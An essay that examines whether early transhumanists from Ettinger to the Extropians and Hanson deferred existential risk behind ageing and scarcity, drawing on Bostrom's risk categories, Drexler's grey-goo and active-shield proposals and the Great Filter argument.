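# Did early transhumanists put off existential risk until ageing, scarcity and suffering were solved?

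## The claim and the terms it uses

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome limits of the human condition such as ageing. The word also refers to a movement that was small and scattered for most of its history. Since the 1960s, its members have written about freezing the dead for later revival, halting ageing, building goods atom by atom and making machines more intelligent than people. Some of them later founded the academic study of existential risk, which deals with the ways humanity's future could permanently end. On some accounts, the early transhumanists had put off the question of humanity's survival until ageing, scarcity and suffering were solved.

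### Transhumanism and its early period

In a 2015 interview published as *Looking to the future of technology and human being* (Sandberg and Diéguez, 2020), the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg defined transhumanism as the view that the human condition is not fixed, that people can and should question and change it, and that applied reason lets them do so. Sandberg, who led the Swedish Transhumanist Association from 1996 to 2000, added that the movement has no common theory of value. He had found existentialists, Christians, Buddhists, libertarians and social democrats in it. Claims about what early transhumanists believed as a group therefore need some care.

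The early period runs from the 1960s to about 2002. Most of the dates below come from *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who took part in the movement. In 1962 Robert Ettinger published *The Prospect of Immortality*, which launched cryonics, the practice of freezing people at death in the hope that later medicine can repair and revive them. F. M. Esfandiary, who later renamed himself FM-2030, taught in New York in the 1960s and gathered a group of optimistic futurists called the UpWingers. Through the 1970s and 1980s, enthusiasts for life extension, cryonics and space settlement mostly kept to their own clubs, and Bostrom doubts that they shared a worldview. Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, on manufacturing with molecular machines, in 1986. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988, and the group that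 formed around it, the Extropians, had an institute from 1992 and a busy mailing list. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998.

It is sensible to stop at about 2002 because Bostrom's paper on existential risk appeared that year, and any transhumanist who ignored the topic afterwards was ignoring one that already had a name and a definition.

The starting date is more arbitrary. *Cosmos-politanism*, a study of transhumanist ideas about world order, begins between the two world wars and covers both Marxist plans for a world state and later market utopias. Starting there would also bring in a dispute about the dangers of technology that is older than the organised movement. The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane predicted in 1923 that science would make people healthier, cleverer and richer. Bertrand Russell argued the following year that, without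 more kindliness in the world, technological power would mainly increase people's ability to harm one another.

### Existential risk

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached this definition by sorting risks by scope, which can be personal, local or global, and by intensity, which can be endurable or terminal. Victims may recover from an endurable risk, while a terminal one kills them or cripples them for good. A car theft is personal and endurable, a fatal car crash is personal and terminal, and a genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom thought an all-out nuclear war between the superpowers might have qualified, but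 a smaller nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers more than extinction, which complicates any test of the early writers. One of his categories, the "crunch", covers futures in which human life goes on but humanity permanently loses the chance to develop into posthumans, beings whose capacities far exceed those of present humans. By this definition, an author in 1975 who never mentioned nuclear war but warned that timid governments might shut down research on ageing for ever would have been worried about an existential risk, though most readers would say the author had overlooked the subject. For the decades before 2001, the fairer test is whether people discussed human extinction, or an equally permanent collapse, under any name.

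Later commentators disagree about how well the concept of existential risk suits transhumanism. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* (Torres and Sirius), Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of transhumanism, argues that the two were tied from the start, because existential risk originally meant anything that might prevent a posthuman civilisation. Bostrom's definition does not mention posthumans, though his categories do. Steve Fuller, writing in 2015 for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, found Bostrom's notion "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treats risk as a threat and not as an opportunity. Sandberg thinks that concern about existential risk follows from the transhumanist outlook, because if the human condition can change deeply, it can also change for the worse or disappear, and the more value the future might hold,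 the more serious a threat to it becomes. That inference looks sound, but only documents from 1970 or 1990 can show whether anyone drew it then.

### The problems-first ordering

The claim is that early transhumanists wanted to solve ageing, scarcity and suffering first and secure humanity's long-term survival afterwards. We can call this the problems-first ordering. No known text from the period states all of it, so it is a reconstruction, and much of its appeal comes from a general impression of what early transhumanists cared about.

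That picture is easy to find. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) says the transhumanists Bostrom met as a student were free spirits who shared an enthusiasm for radically improving human biology and lifespans, and it calls existential risks "little-known" as of 2001. *Requiem for the hopes of a pre-AI world*, a 2026 essay by someone who became a transhumanist in the late 1980s, comes a little closer to a ranking. It says that one should at the very least try to reverse ageing, and beyond that may hope for a world as idyllic as possible. But this is a recollection from nearly forty years later. It also ranks hopes, and someone can hope for long life above all while thinking that preventing a war is the most urgent job.

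### Four things that "sidelined" could mean

To say that someone sidelined human survival can describe at least four attitudes, and only one of them is the problems-first ordering.

The weakest is silence, where a writer on the future never mentions extinction. Silence means little unless other people were discussing the subject, as they were after 1945. Beard and Torres (2024) recount in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* how the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* created its Doomsday Clock in 1947, with the hands at seven minutes to midnight, and moved them to two minutes in 1953 after the first thermonuclear tests. Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned in 1955 that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Isaac Asimov published a book on the possible catastrophes in 1979. A futurist of the 1970s would almost certainly have heard about the possibility of extinction.

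An early transhumanist could have written little about existential risk without meaning to put it off. An advocate of cryonics, for example, might have felt that other people were already campaigning against nuclear war. When Bostrom surveyed existential risk in 2002, he found little systematic work on it by anyone. He attributed this to the novelty of the technologies behind the gravest risks, the speculative and interdisciplinary nature of the subject, and people's reluctance to think about something so depressing. None of these causes is specific to transhumanists, so a gap in their writings counts against them only where their contemporaries gave the subject more attention.

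Explicit postponement is a much stronger finding. It is the problems-first ordering in the strict sense, in which a writer names existential risk and says it should be dealt with after ageing, scarcity or suffering. Evidence for it must come from a text that mentions both the risk and the problem and connects them with a "first" or a "then". A passage that praises longer life without mentioning extinction is not enough, and neither is one that calls ageing urgent without comparing it to anything.

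A writer might also work on ageing or scarcity in the belief that success would make the world safer. If nations fight over land and fuel, abundance removes a motive for war, and people who expect to live for centuries have a personal reason to care what happens in them. Such a writer has not put survival off, since it is one of the reasons for the work. To show this, a text has to claim that the cure would reduce the danger, not merely express hope for both. A writer who was mistaken about that claim would still not have been indifferent to the danger.

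Finally, a writer might hold that faster technology was the best protection, perhaps because a defence has to exist before the weapon it is meant to stop, or because settlements in space would survive a disaster on Earth. Such writers have usually taken the danger quite seriously. A critic can call them reckless, but "sidelined" seems the wrong word for how they treated the risk. Evidence of this view would be a writer recommending speed for the sake of safety. A call for speed because people are dying of old age would not count.

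### What would count as evidence

All four attitudes can lead to the same spending. A group that spends all its money on longevity research may never have thought about extinction, may have planned to address it later, or may regard the research as the best available protection against it. The group's stated reasons distinguish these cases, so the evidence has to come mostly from declarations of principle and published arguments.

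People write manifestos to recruit, and large groups write them by compromise. More than fifty people commented on drafts of the World Transhumanist Association's introductory FAQ, so it is better evidence of what members could all accept than of how any of them ranked those ideas. Records of debate include worries that manifestos leave out, but they are poor evidence of priorities. Bostrom recalls that the Extropians' mailing list also attracted people who enjoyed futuristic ideas without being joiners. A long thread about doomsday on that list would refute the claim that the topic was ignored there, but it would not show how much priority the Extropians as a group gave it.

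Money and staff time are harder to fake, but they also reflect what funders want. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, just after the early period, is an example. Its first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was an EU-funded study of human enhancement, when it had only three salaried researchers besides the director. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, explains that money was short and that researchers sometimes took on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". The project alone therefore doesn't show that Bostrom ranked enhancement above extinction, and he had published the paper that defined existential risk four years before it began. Sandberg was one of the three researchers, and he warns readers that his account is not unbiased. He also lists enhancement among the institute's main interests, so the grant was probably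 not just a source of income. For most of the early period, there was too little money for spending to reveal much about priorities. As late as 2005 the World Transhumanist Association, with about 3,000 members, still ran entirely on volunteers.

### When waiting is reasonable

Putting off work on existential risk makes sense if the risk in the meantime is very small, if the work that comes first also lowers the risk, or if nobody can yet do anything useful about it.

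Waiting because nothing can be done about a risk has respectable support. Bostrom thinks that, apart from rare asteroid or comet impacts, there were probably no significant existential risks before the mid-twentieth century, and certainly none that anyone could have done something about. The Future of Humanity Institute later applied similar reasoning to its own agenda. According to Sandberg, its staff accepted that many worthy topics were best left to others or to the future, and tried to work where extra effort would achieve most. But this reason for waiting holds only if study and planning, as well as engineering, can do nothing about the risk. In the 2015 interview, Sandberg warned that "we may not get a second chance" if analysis waits until new superweapons are a virtual certainty.

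The conditions also have to be checked separately for each hazard. A writer in 1965 could plausibly say that self-replicating machines were too remote to do much about, but could not easily say the same of hydrogen bombs, which already existed in large numbers. Bostrom judges that all-out nuclear war had a substantial probability in those years. To excuse leaving that risk for later, the writer would need one of the other two defences.

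The strongest argument against waiting is that extinction cannot be undone. If a society neglects poverty for fifty years, the people who were poor in that time lose a great deal, but the society can still start to address it. If humanity dies out in year thirty, that work never starts, and research on ageing ends too. Bostrom observes that societies have mostly learned to manage danger by trial and error, because epidemics, earthquakes and car accidents happen repeatedly. Trial and error cannot work for extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

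A defender of the problems-first ordering could fairly reply that death from old age is also irreversible for the person who dies, and that every year of delay in curing ageing brings a great many such deaths. Each is a terminal outcome of personal scope on Bostrom's grid. Irreversibility alone therefore does not settle the ranking, which also depends on how those deaths are weighed against the loss of the whole future. Still, humanity can return to the problem of ageing after a delay, whereas extinction would end its work on every problem.

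An invented number helps to show what waiting costs. Suppose that the chance of extinction is 0.2% a year, the same every year, and that for fifty years nobody attends to it. Humanity has to get through fifty years in a row at 99.8% each:

$$0.998^{50} \approx 0.905$$

At a risk of 0.2% a year, humanity's chance of surviving the first fifty years is about 90.5%, which leaves a 9.5% chance that it doesn't survive until attention to the risk begins. (Adding 0.2% fifty times gives 10%, which is slightly too high because a later year's risk only matters if humanity has survived until then.) Even perfect protection from year fifty-one onwards cannot raise the overall chance of survival above 90.5%.

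Postponement accounts for only the part of the 9.5% risk that earlier attention would have removed. If an early start could have halved the yearly risk to 0.1%, the chance of surviving the fifty years would have been about 95.1%, and waiting would have lowered it by about 4.6 percentage points. If an early start could have achieved nothing, waiting would have made no difference. If work on scarcity would by itself have halved the risk from the beginning, people who put scarcity first would have reached the same 95.1% without a separate programme for survival. At a yearly risk of 0.002%, a hundredth of the original 0.2%, the total risk over fifty years is only about 0.1%.

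The constant rate is probably the least realistic assumption in the example. If the risk is zero for twenty-five years and 0.4% a year for the next twenty-five, the chance of survival is again about 90.5%, but someone who waits twenty-five years before starting work on protection loses nothing, as long as the protection takes no time to prepare. In the 1960s, dangers from technologies that did not yet exist may have looked rather like this, unlike the danger from nuclear weapons, which already existed.

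## Long life, abundance and technological danger before 1988

The movement that organised in 1988 took most of its ideas from a handful of popular books. Robert Ettinger's and F. M. Esfandiary's books fit the usual picture of early transhumanism fairly well, because they are mainly about living longer and in abundance. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* is an exception. Drexler promises at least as much as the others, but he also spends two chapters on how the promised machines might destroy life on Earth and what people could do about it.

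### Ettinger's condition

In *The Prospect of Immortality*, Ettinger (1964) based his case for cryonics on the fact that extreme cold preserves a dead body almost indefinitely. His case also depended on the assumption that, if civilisation endures, medicine will eventually be able to repair nearly any damage, including old age and the harm done by freezing.

Two years after the Cuban missile crisis, Ettinger's readers would have known how civilisation might end. But he treated its survival as a condition of his argument and did not make it a task for his programme. A profile of him in VICE quotes a later passage that opens "If civilization endures, if the Golden Age materializes" and goes straight on to the wonders that would follow. On the dust jacket of the 1965 British edition of his book, the publisher warned of the "enormous economic problem of over-population" but did not mention war.

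Cryonics ought to make people care a great deal about catastrophe, because a frozen person needs society to keep working until they are revived and can do nothing to help it. Ettinger, profiled in old age in Lepore's *The Iceman*, expected to wait between fifty and two hundred years. At the invented risk of 0.2% a year used earlier, civilisation would have only about a 67% chance of lasting two hundred years. At that risk, preventing a nuclear war could do as much for a cryonics patient as a better freezing method.

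Ettinger argued that people who expect very long lives will behave better. As VICE quotes him, the people we meet in business "can no longer be counted upon to fade away and disappear", so someone who cheats a customer may have to face that customer for centuries. His book has sections called "Stability and the Golden Rule" and "The Long View as Panacea". The second title suggests he expected a longer horizon to solve many problems besides dishonest business.

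That tentatively places Ettinger among the writers who thought a cure for ageing would also make the world safer. This is uncertain because the passage on repeat business is about how individuals treat each other, while the survival of civilisation in 1964 depended on a few governments with hydrogen bombs. He did not say that people should cure ageing first and prevent nuclear war afterwards.

### Would longer lives make people more careful?

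Ettinger's idea that longer lives would make people more prudent is still in use. A recent article in the online magazine Merion West applies it to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The article argues that if research on ageing succeeds, some of us may still be alive in the distant future, so people today have a practical and personal reason to care how their actions affect it.

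There are really two arguments here, one about reciprocity and one about self-interest, and they fail in different places.

Reciprocity is Ettinger's version. Suppose that cheating someone brings a one-off gain $g$, but that the victim then refuses to cooperate, which costs the cheat $c$ in every later dealing. If the chance of another dealing after each one is $w$, the expected number of later dealings is $w/(1-w)$, and honesty pays when

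$$g < c \cdot \frac{w}{1-w}.$$

If $w$ is 0.5, the cheat can expect one more dealing. If $w$ is 0.99, the cheat can expect 99 more, so cheating has to be very lucrative to be worth it. Longer lives should raise $w$, at least where people stay in contact and can recognise each other.

This mechanism is weakest for the acts that matter most here, because anyone who destroys civilisation will have no later dealings with the victims. Fear of retaliation may still prevent a nuclear attack, but only if the other side can strike back within the hour, and it works just as well on people who expect to die at seventy-five.

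Self-interest looks more promising. Take a person who has forty years left before dying of old age, and who meanwhile faces a 0.1% yearly risk of a fatal accident and a 0.2% yearly risk of dying in a global catastrophe. The chance that the catastrophe is what kills this person is about 7.5%. Now remove ageing and leave the other risks alone. The catastrophe becomes the cause of death in two cases out of three, simply because nothing else except accidents is left. (Cryonicists had noticed at least the part about accidents: a writer for VICE recalls receiving a pamphlet from them on misadventure as a cause of death in immortal populations.)

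The years of life at stake grow even faster than the probabilities. Without ageing, the person can expect to live about another 333 years, which is one year divided by the total yearly risk. Halving the risk of catastrophe raises this to 500. If the person will die of old age in forty years anyway, the same reduction adds only about nine months. On these numbers, ending ageing makes that reduction more than two hundred times as valuable to the individual.

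But very few people value a year of life in the twenty-fourth century as highly as next year. At a discount rate of 3% a year, halving the risk is worth about 0.95 discounted years to someone who does not age and 0.35 to someone who does, so the two-hundredfold difference shrinks to less than threefold. The argument therefore depends heavily on long-lived people also becoming more patient. They might, since people are impatient partly because they may not be around later, but they might equally go on planning a decade at a time, as most people do now.

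Even a patient person can do very little alone to prevent nuclear war. Everybody benefits if a war is prevented, whether or not they helped, so most people have a reason to leave the work to others, however long they expect to live. Longer lives would not clearly make the few people with influence safer either. A ruler who expects to hold power for five centuries has more to lose from a war, but also more to lose to a rival, and might strike early to remove one.

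It is hard to find evidence on any of this, since nobody has yet had a lifespan of centuries to look forward to. Cryonics customers come closest, because they at least hope for one, and their early record is discouraging. bheater, in *Would you like to be alive in the year 5000 AD?*, recounts what happened to the people frozen before 1974. Only one of them, Bedford, is still preserved. The companies that stored the others failed, and the bodies thawed. This shows that a strong interest in the far future did not produce institutions able to last even a few decades, though it is a test of small firms with unreliable funding and not of whole societies. (It is also fair to say that the customers with the most at stake were in no position to intervene.)

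People have also cared about a distant future they did not expect to see. *Visions of Immortality and the Death of the Eternal City*, an essay on Augustine and the ancient city, points out that pagan citizens risked their lives for their city in the hope of being remembered there and living on through their descendants. Augustine asked what such remembrance was worth beside the actual immortality that Christ offered. That immortality was in heaven, so it gave believers less reason to worry about the city, whereas Ettinger's would be on Earth and would need the city to survive. Still, the example suggests that people can care about posterity because of family, honour and memory. It is unclear whether they would keep those motives if they no longer expected anyone to outlive them.

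Longer life would probably give people somewhat better reasons to be careful, though they might well not act on them. That makes Ettinger's hope reasonable, but it would not justify treating research on ageing as a substitute for work on preventing war.

### Esfandiary and the politics of optimism

F. M. Esfandiary wrote about the future as a political cause. Reason's joint review, *Optimism One; Up-Wingers*, gives the subtitles of his 1970 and 1973 books as *The Emerging Radicalism* and *A Futurist Manifesto*. In the second, he proposed replacing the division between left and right with one between people who accept the limits of human life and people who do not. Bidoun's *The Future Takes Forever* describes him as "both prophet and showman". He spread his message through books, newspaper essays, lectures and business consulting.

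Abundance was central to Esfandiary's promises. Gizmodo's *Up-Wing Priorities (1981)* reprints part of a magazine article in which he described the world of about 2010. People would live all over the planet and beyond it, with plenty of everything. Disease would be gone, life expectancy would be indefinite, and death would be a rare accident that medicine could reverse. All of this would seem ordinary to them. He has ageing, scarcity and much of suffering disappear together within thirty years. He does not rank them or describe a later stage in which people turn to securing their survival.

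Esfandiary's treatment of pessimism is more revealing than the dates. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, which names him as a significant influence on Max More, quotes his complaint in the manifesto that the establishment of right and left is "resigned to humanity's basic predicament" and only tries to make life better within it. Up-Wingers, he writes, "accept no human predicament as permanent" and no tragedy as irreversible.

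This is an encouraging reply to someone who thinks poverty or old age will always be with us, and it may even be right. But it doesn't answer a warning about extinction, because extinction really would be irreversible. Someone who divides the world into the hopeful and the resigned can easily hear a warning of catastrophe as resignation, though the person giving it may not be resigned at all. A physicist who campaigns against hydrogen bombs, for example, presumably thinks that campaigning can work.

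Esfandiary forecast abundance but did not argue that it would prevent catastrophe, so his position differs from Ettinger's. The closest description of his attitude is silence, because the end of humanity has no role in his programme. He had heard the warnings, since his whole politics was a reaction against gloom. But he was not postponing the issue, because he did not regard human survival as a problem still to be solved.

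### Drexler's replicators

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) promised both long life and abundance. Its central machine is the assembler, a molecule-sized device that would build things by placing atoms as instructed. Drexler expected assemblers to make goods cheaply, repair cells, and revive people who had been frozen. Marvin Minsky, the artificial intelligence researcher who wrote the foreword, recommended the book for showing how the new technology might be directed "toward wealth or poverty, health or sickness, peace or war".

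Assemblers could make goods cheaply because they could also make more assemblers. Drexler imagined one that contains a billion atoms and handles a million atoms a second, so that it copies itself in a thousand seconds. The two machines then make two more, and the total doubles every thousand seconds. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, or 36 doublings:

$$2^{36} \approx 69 \text{ billion}.$$

The machines would together weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two days, if they had not run out of raw material long before.

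Whether such a machine is useful or catastrophic depends mostly on what it can use as raw material. A replicator that needs special chemicals stops when they run out, but one that can live on ordinary organic matter and sunlight would continue until it had used up the biosphere. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later technical survey, quotes Drexler's warning that tough, omnivorous artificial bacteria could out-compete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Artificial plants with leaves no better than the solar cells of the time could crowd out real plants and leave animals nothing to eat. People who followed nanotechnology called this the grey goo problem. Drexler's point about the name was that a replicator could out-compete all living things without being interesting or valuable in any way.

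In the accidental version, someone builds a replicator that can survive in the open and then loses control of it. Drexler concluded that certain accidents with assemblers must never happen, even once. He was at least as worried about deliberate use. A government could design replicators as weapons, something like programmable germs, or use them to produce conventional weapons in enormous numbers very quickly. Replicators directed by advanced artificial intelligence could also seize and run a territory, which nuclear bombs can only destroy. He feared too that such a government might dispose of its own people, since it would have machines to do the work and fighting for which even brutal states have needed their subjects. He wrote that humanity's future would probably be "both exciting and short" unless it learned to live safely with these machines.

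Drexler later revised his view of the accidental danger. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reports on a paper in which he accepted that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines and can be inherently safe. This important correction to the engineering does not change what he believed in 1986, when he told a large general readership that a technology he hoped for might end life on Earth.

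### Why not ban it?

Drexler rejected the option of not building a technology this dangerous. He argued that if worried researchers individually gave up the work, less worried ones would carry on, and that if one country or all the democracies banned it, governments he trusted less would take the lead.

A worldwide treaty would avoid that problem but would be extremely hard to enforce. Inspectors can look for uranium enrichment plants because they are large and use a lot of power, but molecular research needs only small laboratories, and much of it looks like ordinary chemistry, biology or computing. No single step towards an assembler is obviously the one to ban, and many steps are worth taking anyway for the better drugs, materials and computer chips they produce. If some governments kept the treaty while others secretly broke it, the result might be worse than having no treaty. The last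 possibility was suppression by force. One power would have to subdue every other, including those with nuclear weapons, and then police the world's laboratories indefinitely. Drexler thought this was no safer than the danger it was supposed to remove.

The argument is strong against a permanent, total ban but weaker against delay. An imperfect treaty can still slow a technology down by cutting its funding and making the work disreputable, and the designers of a defence might need those few extra years. Drexler's own plan also required time, which he proposed to gain by keeping a lead over rivals.

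### Active shields

His proposed defence was an "active shield", a population of tiny machines spread through the environment that could recognise and destroy dangerous replicators. He compared the machines to white blood cells, and called the shield active to distinguish it from a wall, which only stands in the way.

The shield has to be in place before an outbreak because the machines multiply by doubling, so most of the growth always comes in the latest few doublings. In Drexler's example, their number rises from fewer than six billion to 69 billion in an hour. By the time anyone notices an outbreak, there may be no time left to design a response.

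The designers of a shield must also allow for anything that an intelligent enemy could build after studying it, not just the bad weather and careless users that ordinary engineers plan for. Drexler suggested that they run the arms race themselves in the laboratory, inventing attacks and then defences until they found a defence that reliably won. He expected this to need automated engineering, since people alone would be too slow.

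To let designers experiment safely before any shield existed, Drexler proposed sealed laboratories that would let out information but not replicators, and would destroy their contents if someone tried to open them. He also thought deliberately limited assemblers could provide many of the benefits in the meantime. His overall strategy was for cautious democracies to reach the technology first, keep it contained, and use their lead to build shields, which they could then extend to everyone. Other countries would have less reason to fear a shield that could only defend than a new weapon.

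A planetary shield would itself probably have to be a self-replicating system, released everywhere and designed to destroy whatever it classified as a threat. If it made an error, it could cause the damage it was meant to prevent, much as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. Whoever decided what counted as a threat would have alarming power. The plan also assumes that the leaders stay ahead long enough to finish the shield, but trying to stay ahead might push them to cut corners. This worry grew in later discussions of a nanotechnology race.

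Whatever its weaknesses, Drexler's plan did not postpone work on survival until scarcity was solved. He could hardly have proposed that, because in his account the assemblers that would end scarcity would also create the danger. Shields developed after unrestricted assemblers might therefore come too late.

He belongs mainly with those who looked to technology for protection, though he did not recommend speed for its own sake. He wanted careful people to develop the technology before careless ones did, and then to hold back its most dangerous uses until the shields were ready. He also shared some of Ettinger's hope. In a chapter on longer life, he suggested that people with a personal stake in the future would look further ahead and care more about what they saw, which would improve humanity's chances of survival. He also suggested that the prospect of great wealth might reduce the urge to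 fight over scarce resources. He did not rely on these effects, because he thought human conflicts ran too deep for any simple change to remove them.

### The Foresight Institute

Drexler and Christine Peterson, then his wife, founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto in 1986, the year the book came out. According to MIT Technology Review, the institute's stated goal was to organise discussion of the technical and social implications of a change the founders considered inevitable. This goal follows from the book. If nobody can stop the technology, the outcome depends on whether people understand it early enough to choose sensible policies, and in 1986 almost nobody had heard of it.

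Foresight Institute's *1989*, the organisation's own later account of its first conference, lists talks on both the promise and the dangers of nanotechnology. Drexler outlined a design for an assembler, and Greg Fahy of the American Red Cross spoke on using nanotechnology to extend human life radically. Ralph Merkle discussed how to control self-replicating systems, Lester Milbrath asked whether society would be wise enough to use the technology responsibly, and Arthur Kantrowitz argued that research should stay open and not be classified. Foresight had every reason to stress how responsible it was at the start, but a list of speakers and topics is harder to slant than a statement of motives.

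## The Extropians and technological danger, 1988 to 2001

Max More put Drexler's *Engines of Creation* on the short reading list attached to the Extropians' principles, so members who read it would have known about replicators that could destroy all life on Earth. But More did not mention human extinction in the principles, at least in the full versions of 1996 and 1998. Members raised it in essays and on their mailing list, and in 2000 More had to answer a public argument that the technologies he hoped for might end the human race.

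### The magazine, the list and the conferences

*Extropy* ran to 17 issues between 1988 and 1996. Its first subtitle was "Vaccine for Future Shock", according to Deku-shrub, who has put most of the early issues online. The contents list in Reboil's *Extropy* suggests that the editors' interests included death, copying minds into computers, nanotechnology, electronic cash and privately produced law. Julian Simon, an economist who thought that fears about population and resources were mistaken, wrote for two issues. Drexler took part in a forum in issue 12 on "nanarchy", meaning automated police and defence systems. No title on the list refers to nuclear war or the end of humanity, though the articles themselves may discuss them.

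The mailing list began around August 1991. Hal Finney, who wrote about electronic cash for the magazine, joined that month and recalled the early days in *Re: The Extropian Principles* (1996). When the list moved to a new server in July 1996, More reposted the principles because many newer subscribers might never have read them.

More also organised five Extro conferences, which Goertzel (2010) calls the first explicitly transhumanist conferences. The first took place in 1994, and the fourth, in August 1999, dealt with life extension and genetic engineering. The Observer (1995) reported that there were Extropian T-shirts, a special handshake and the greeting "Upward and Outward!"

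### The Extropian Principles

More first printed the Extropian Principles in the sixth issue of the magazine and kept revising them until 2003. They were the closest thing the group had to an official doctrine. He posted a draft of version 3.0 to the list for criticism in *Extropian Principles 3.0* (1998), telling members that the principles "define Extropianism". He thanked Nick Bostrom, among others, for comments on that version.

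The first principle of each version from 1992 onwards includes longer life. In the 1992 text, which the Lifeboat Foundation has reposted, More called for more intelligence, wisdom and personal power, an "unlimited lifespan", expansion into the universe and "infinite existence". By 1996 he had replaced personal power with effectiveness. He changed "unlimited" to "indefinite" in 1998 and to "open-ended" in the 2003 version, as kept by The Rational Argumentator. He did not rank longer life above the other goals in the principle or describe a later stage in which people would turn to securing their survival.

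Humanity or its descendants can expand into the universe for ever only if they don't die out. But More did not say this and, like Ettinger, did not make survival a task for his programme.

In *The Extropian Principles* (1996), More attacked an "apocalyptic environmentalism" that "hallucinates catastrophe" and issues "irresponsible doomsday predictions". He meant warnings about pollution and resources, not about replicators or hydrogen bombs, and he thought markets, new technology and migration into space would solve those environmental problems. Still, a member who had learned to treat environmental warnings as hysteria might well have been slow to take warnings about dangerous technologies seriously.

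*The Extropian Principles* (1998) no longer included that passage. More now wanted members to steer "carefully between complacence and recklessness". He also weakened a claim he shared with Ettinger. In 1996 he had written that longer lives *will* foster wisdom and foresight and restrain recklessness, but in 1998 he wrote only that they *may*. Both versions favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", then almost immediately recommended surging ahead.

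The absence of the word "extinction" from the principles shows little by itself. In 1998 More explained that he had deliberately left out particular technologies and conclusions, so the document would not be expected to discuss grey goo. But he did include a denial that resources were running short, which means the principles addressed one supposed threat to civilisation while omitting the one Drexler had described.

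### What optimism required of a member

More called one of the principles "dynamic optimism" until 1998, when he renamed it "practical optimism". By optimism he meant looking for solutions, taking the initiative and revising strategies that aren't working. Members did not have to believe that things would turn out well. He rejected that belief as a kind of faith, because people who trust God, the state or visiting extraterrestrials to solve their problems tend to sit and wait.

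Someone designing a defence against replicators would fit this description well. So the principle did not forbid work on preventing extinction, and might even have encouraged some.

More also asked members to dismiss gloom and defeatism, and to acknowledge problems without letting them dominate their thinking. That is good advice for a person facing an illness or a business failure, where brooding uses up energy and a failed attempt usually leaves room for another, but it is less suited to a danger that nobody yet knows how to deal with. People may have to dwell on such a danger for years before they can propose anything, and meanwhile they look much like the pessimists More complained about. He also wanted members to refuse "to whine about what cannot be avoided", but someone first has to work out whether a catastrophe can be avoided.

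### Hanson's Great Filter

In 1996 the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote several articles for *Extropy*, first drafted an essay centred on the possible end of humanity. In the revised version, *The Great Filter* (1998), he argued that the emptiness of space is evidence about how long humanity will last, and he thanked Bostrom, Sandberg and several others for comments.

Life spreads into any niche it can use, and Hanson saw no reason why intelligent life should stay on its own planet. Even if most of our descendants stayed at home, a few willing colonists would be enough. He gave humanity a better than one in a thousand chance of starting to spread outwards at close to the speed of light within a million years. Colonists on that scale would rebuild asteroid belts and perhaps stars, and we would see the results. But everything we see looks dead, so none of roughly a billion trillion stars seems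 to have produced such an expansion early enough for us to notice.

Something must therefore stop nearly all matter from getting that far, and Hanson called it the Great Filter. He listed the stages on the way: a suitable star system, a molecule that reproduces, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present position, and finally expansion into space. At least one of these steps must be much harder than it looks, and our prospects depend on whether the hard steps are behind us or ahead.

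Write $p_{\text{past}}$ for the chance that a given star produces something like present-day humanity, and $p_{\text{future}}$ for the chance that such a species goes on to colonise space. With $10^{21}$ stars and no visible colonists, the product of the two cannot be much above one in $10^{21}$:

$$p_{\text{past}} \times p_{\text{future}} \lesssim 10^{-21}$$

Hanson thought that finding life elsewhere would probably be bad news, because the easier it was for life to reach our stage, the worse our prospects are. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if the past steps were so hard that only one star in $10^{20}$ gets as far as we have, our chance of going further could be as high as one in ten. If one star in $10^{12}$ gets this far, our chance is at most about one in a billion.

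Life on Earth got through each of the past steps in a few hundred million years or so, but Hanson argued that the steps could still have been very hard. In his example, someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. The person will nearly always fail, but in the rare hours when all five open, the last two take about 0.24 hours each, although one is ten times harder than the other. Likewise, we are bound to find ourselves on a planet where every step was completed in time, so we can infer little about how hard a step was from how long it took.

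Hanson estimated seven to nine hard biological steps from the fossil record. He took nine and added two other steps, getting the right sort of planet and not destroying ourselves soon. If one case in a hundred gets past each of the eleven steps, one in $100^{11}$, or $10^{22}$, gets past them all, which is enough to explain why we see no sign of other civilizations. Humanity would then have a 1% chance of avoiding self-destruction, but Hanson was not forecasting this. He said the filter need not be spread evenly across the steps, and he thought most of it lay in the evolution of life and intelligence.

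Hanson advised that if a large part of the filter may lie ahead, people should take nuclear war and ecological collapse especially seriously. They might protect ecosystems "even at substantial expense to our economic growth rate", be more cautious about physics experiments that could destroy the world, and give much higher priority to sealed refuges like Biosphere 2, where some people might survive a disaster. He wanted more research on whether such sacrifices were needed.

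In the official principles, More had written in 1996 that the price system prevents "any need for a brake on growth", but here a regular contributor to his magazine was prepared to consider one for the sake of survival. On scarcity, that is close to the reverse of putting off existential risk until the problem was solved.

The argument has gaps, and Hanson discussed several of them. If travel between the stars is practically impossible, an empty sky is weak evidence about whether civilisations survive. The remaining filter might also be a permanent ban on colonisation, which would kill nobody. The argument also doesn't show what the danger is, and it is a poor reason to fear hostile AI in particular, since machines that had replaced their makers could presumably colonise space themselves, and we don't see them either.

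### Joy's case for relinquishment

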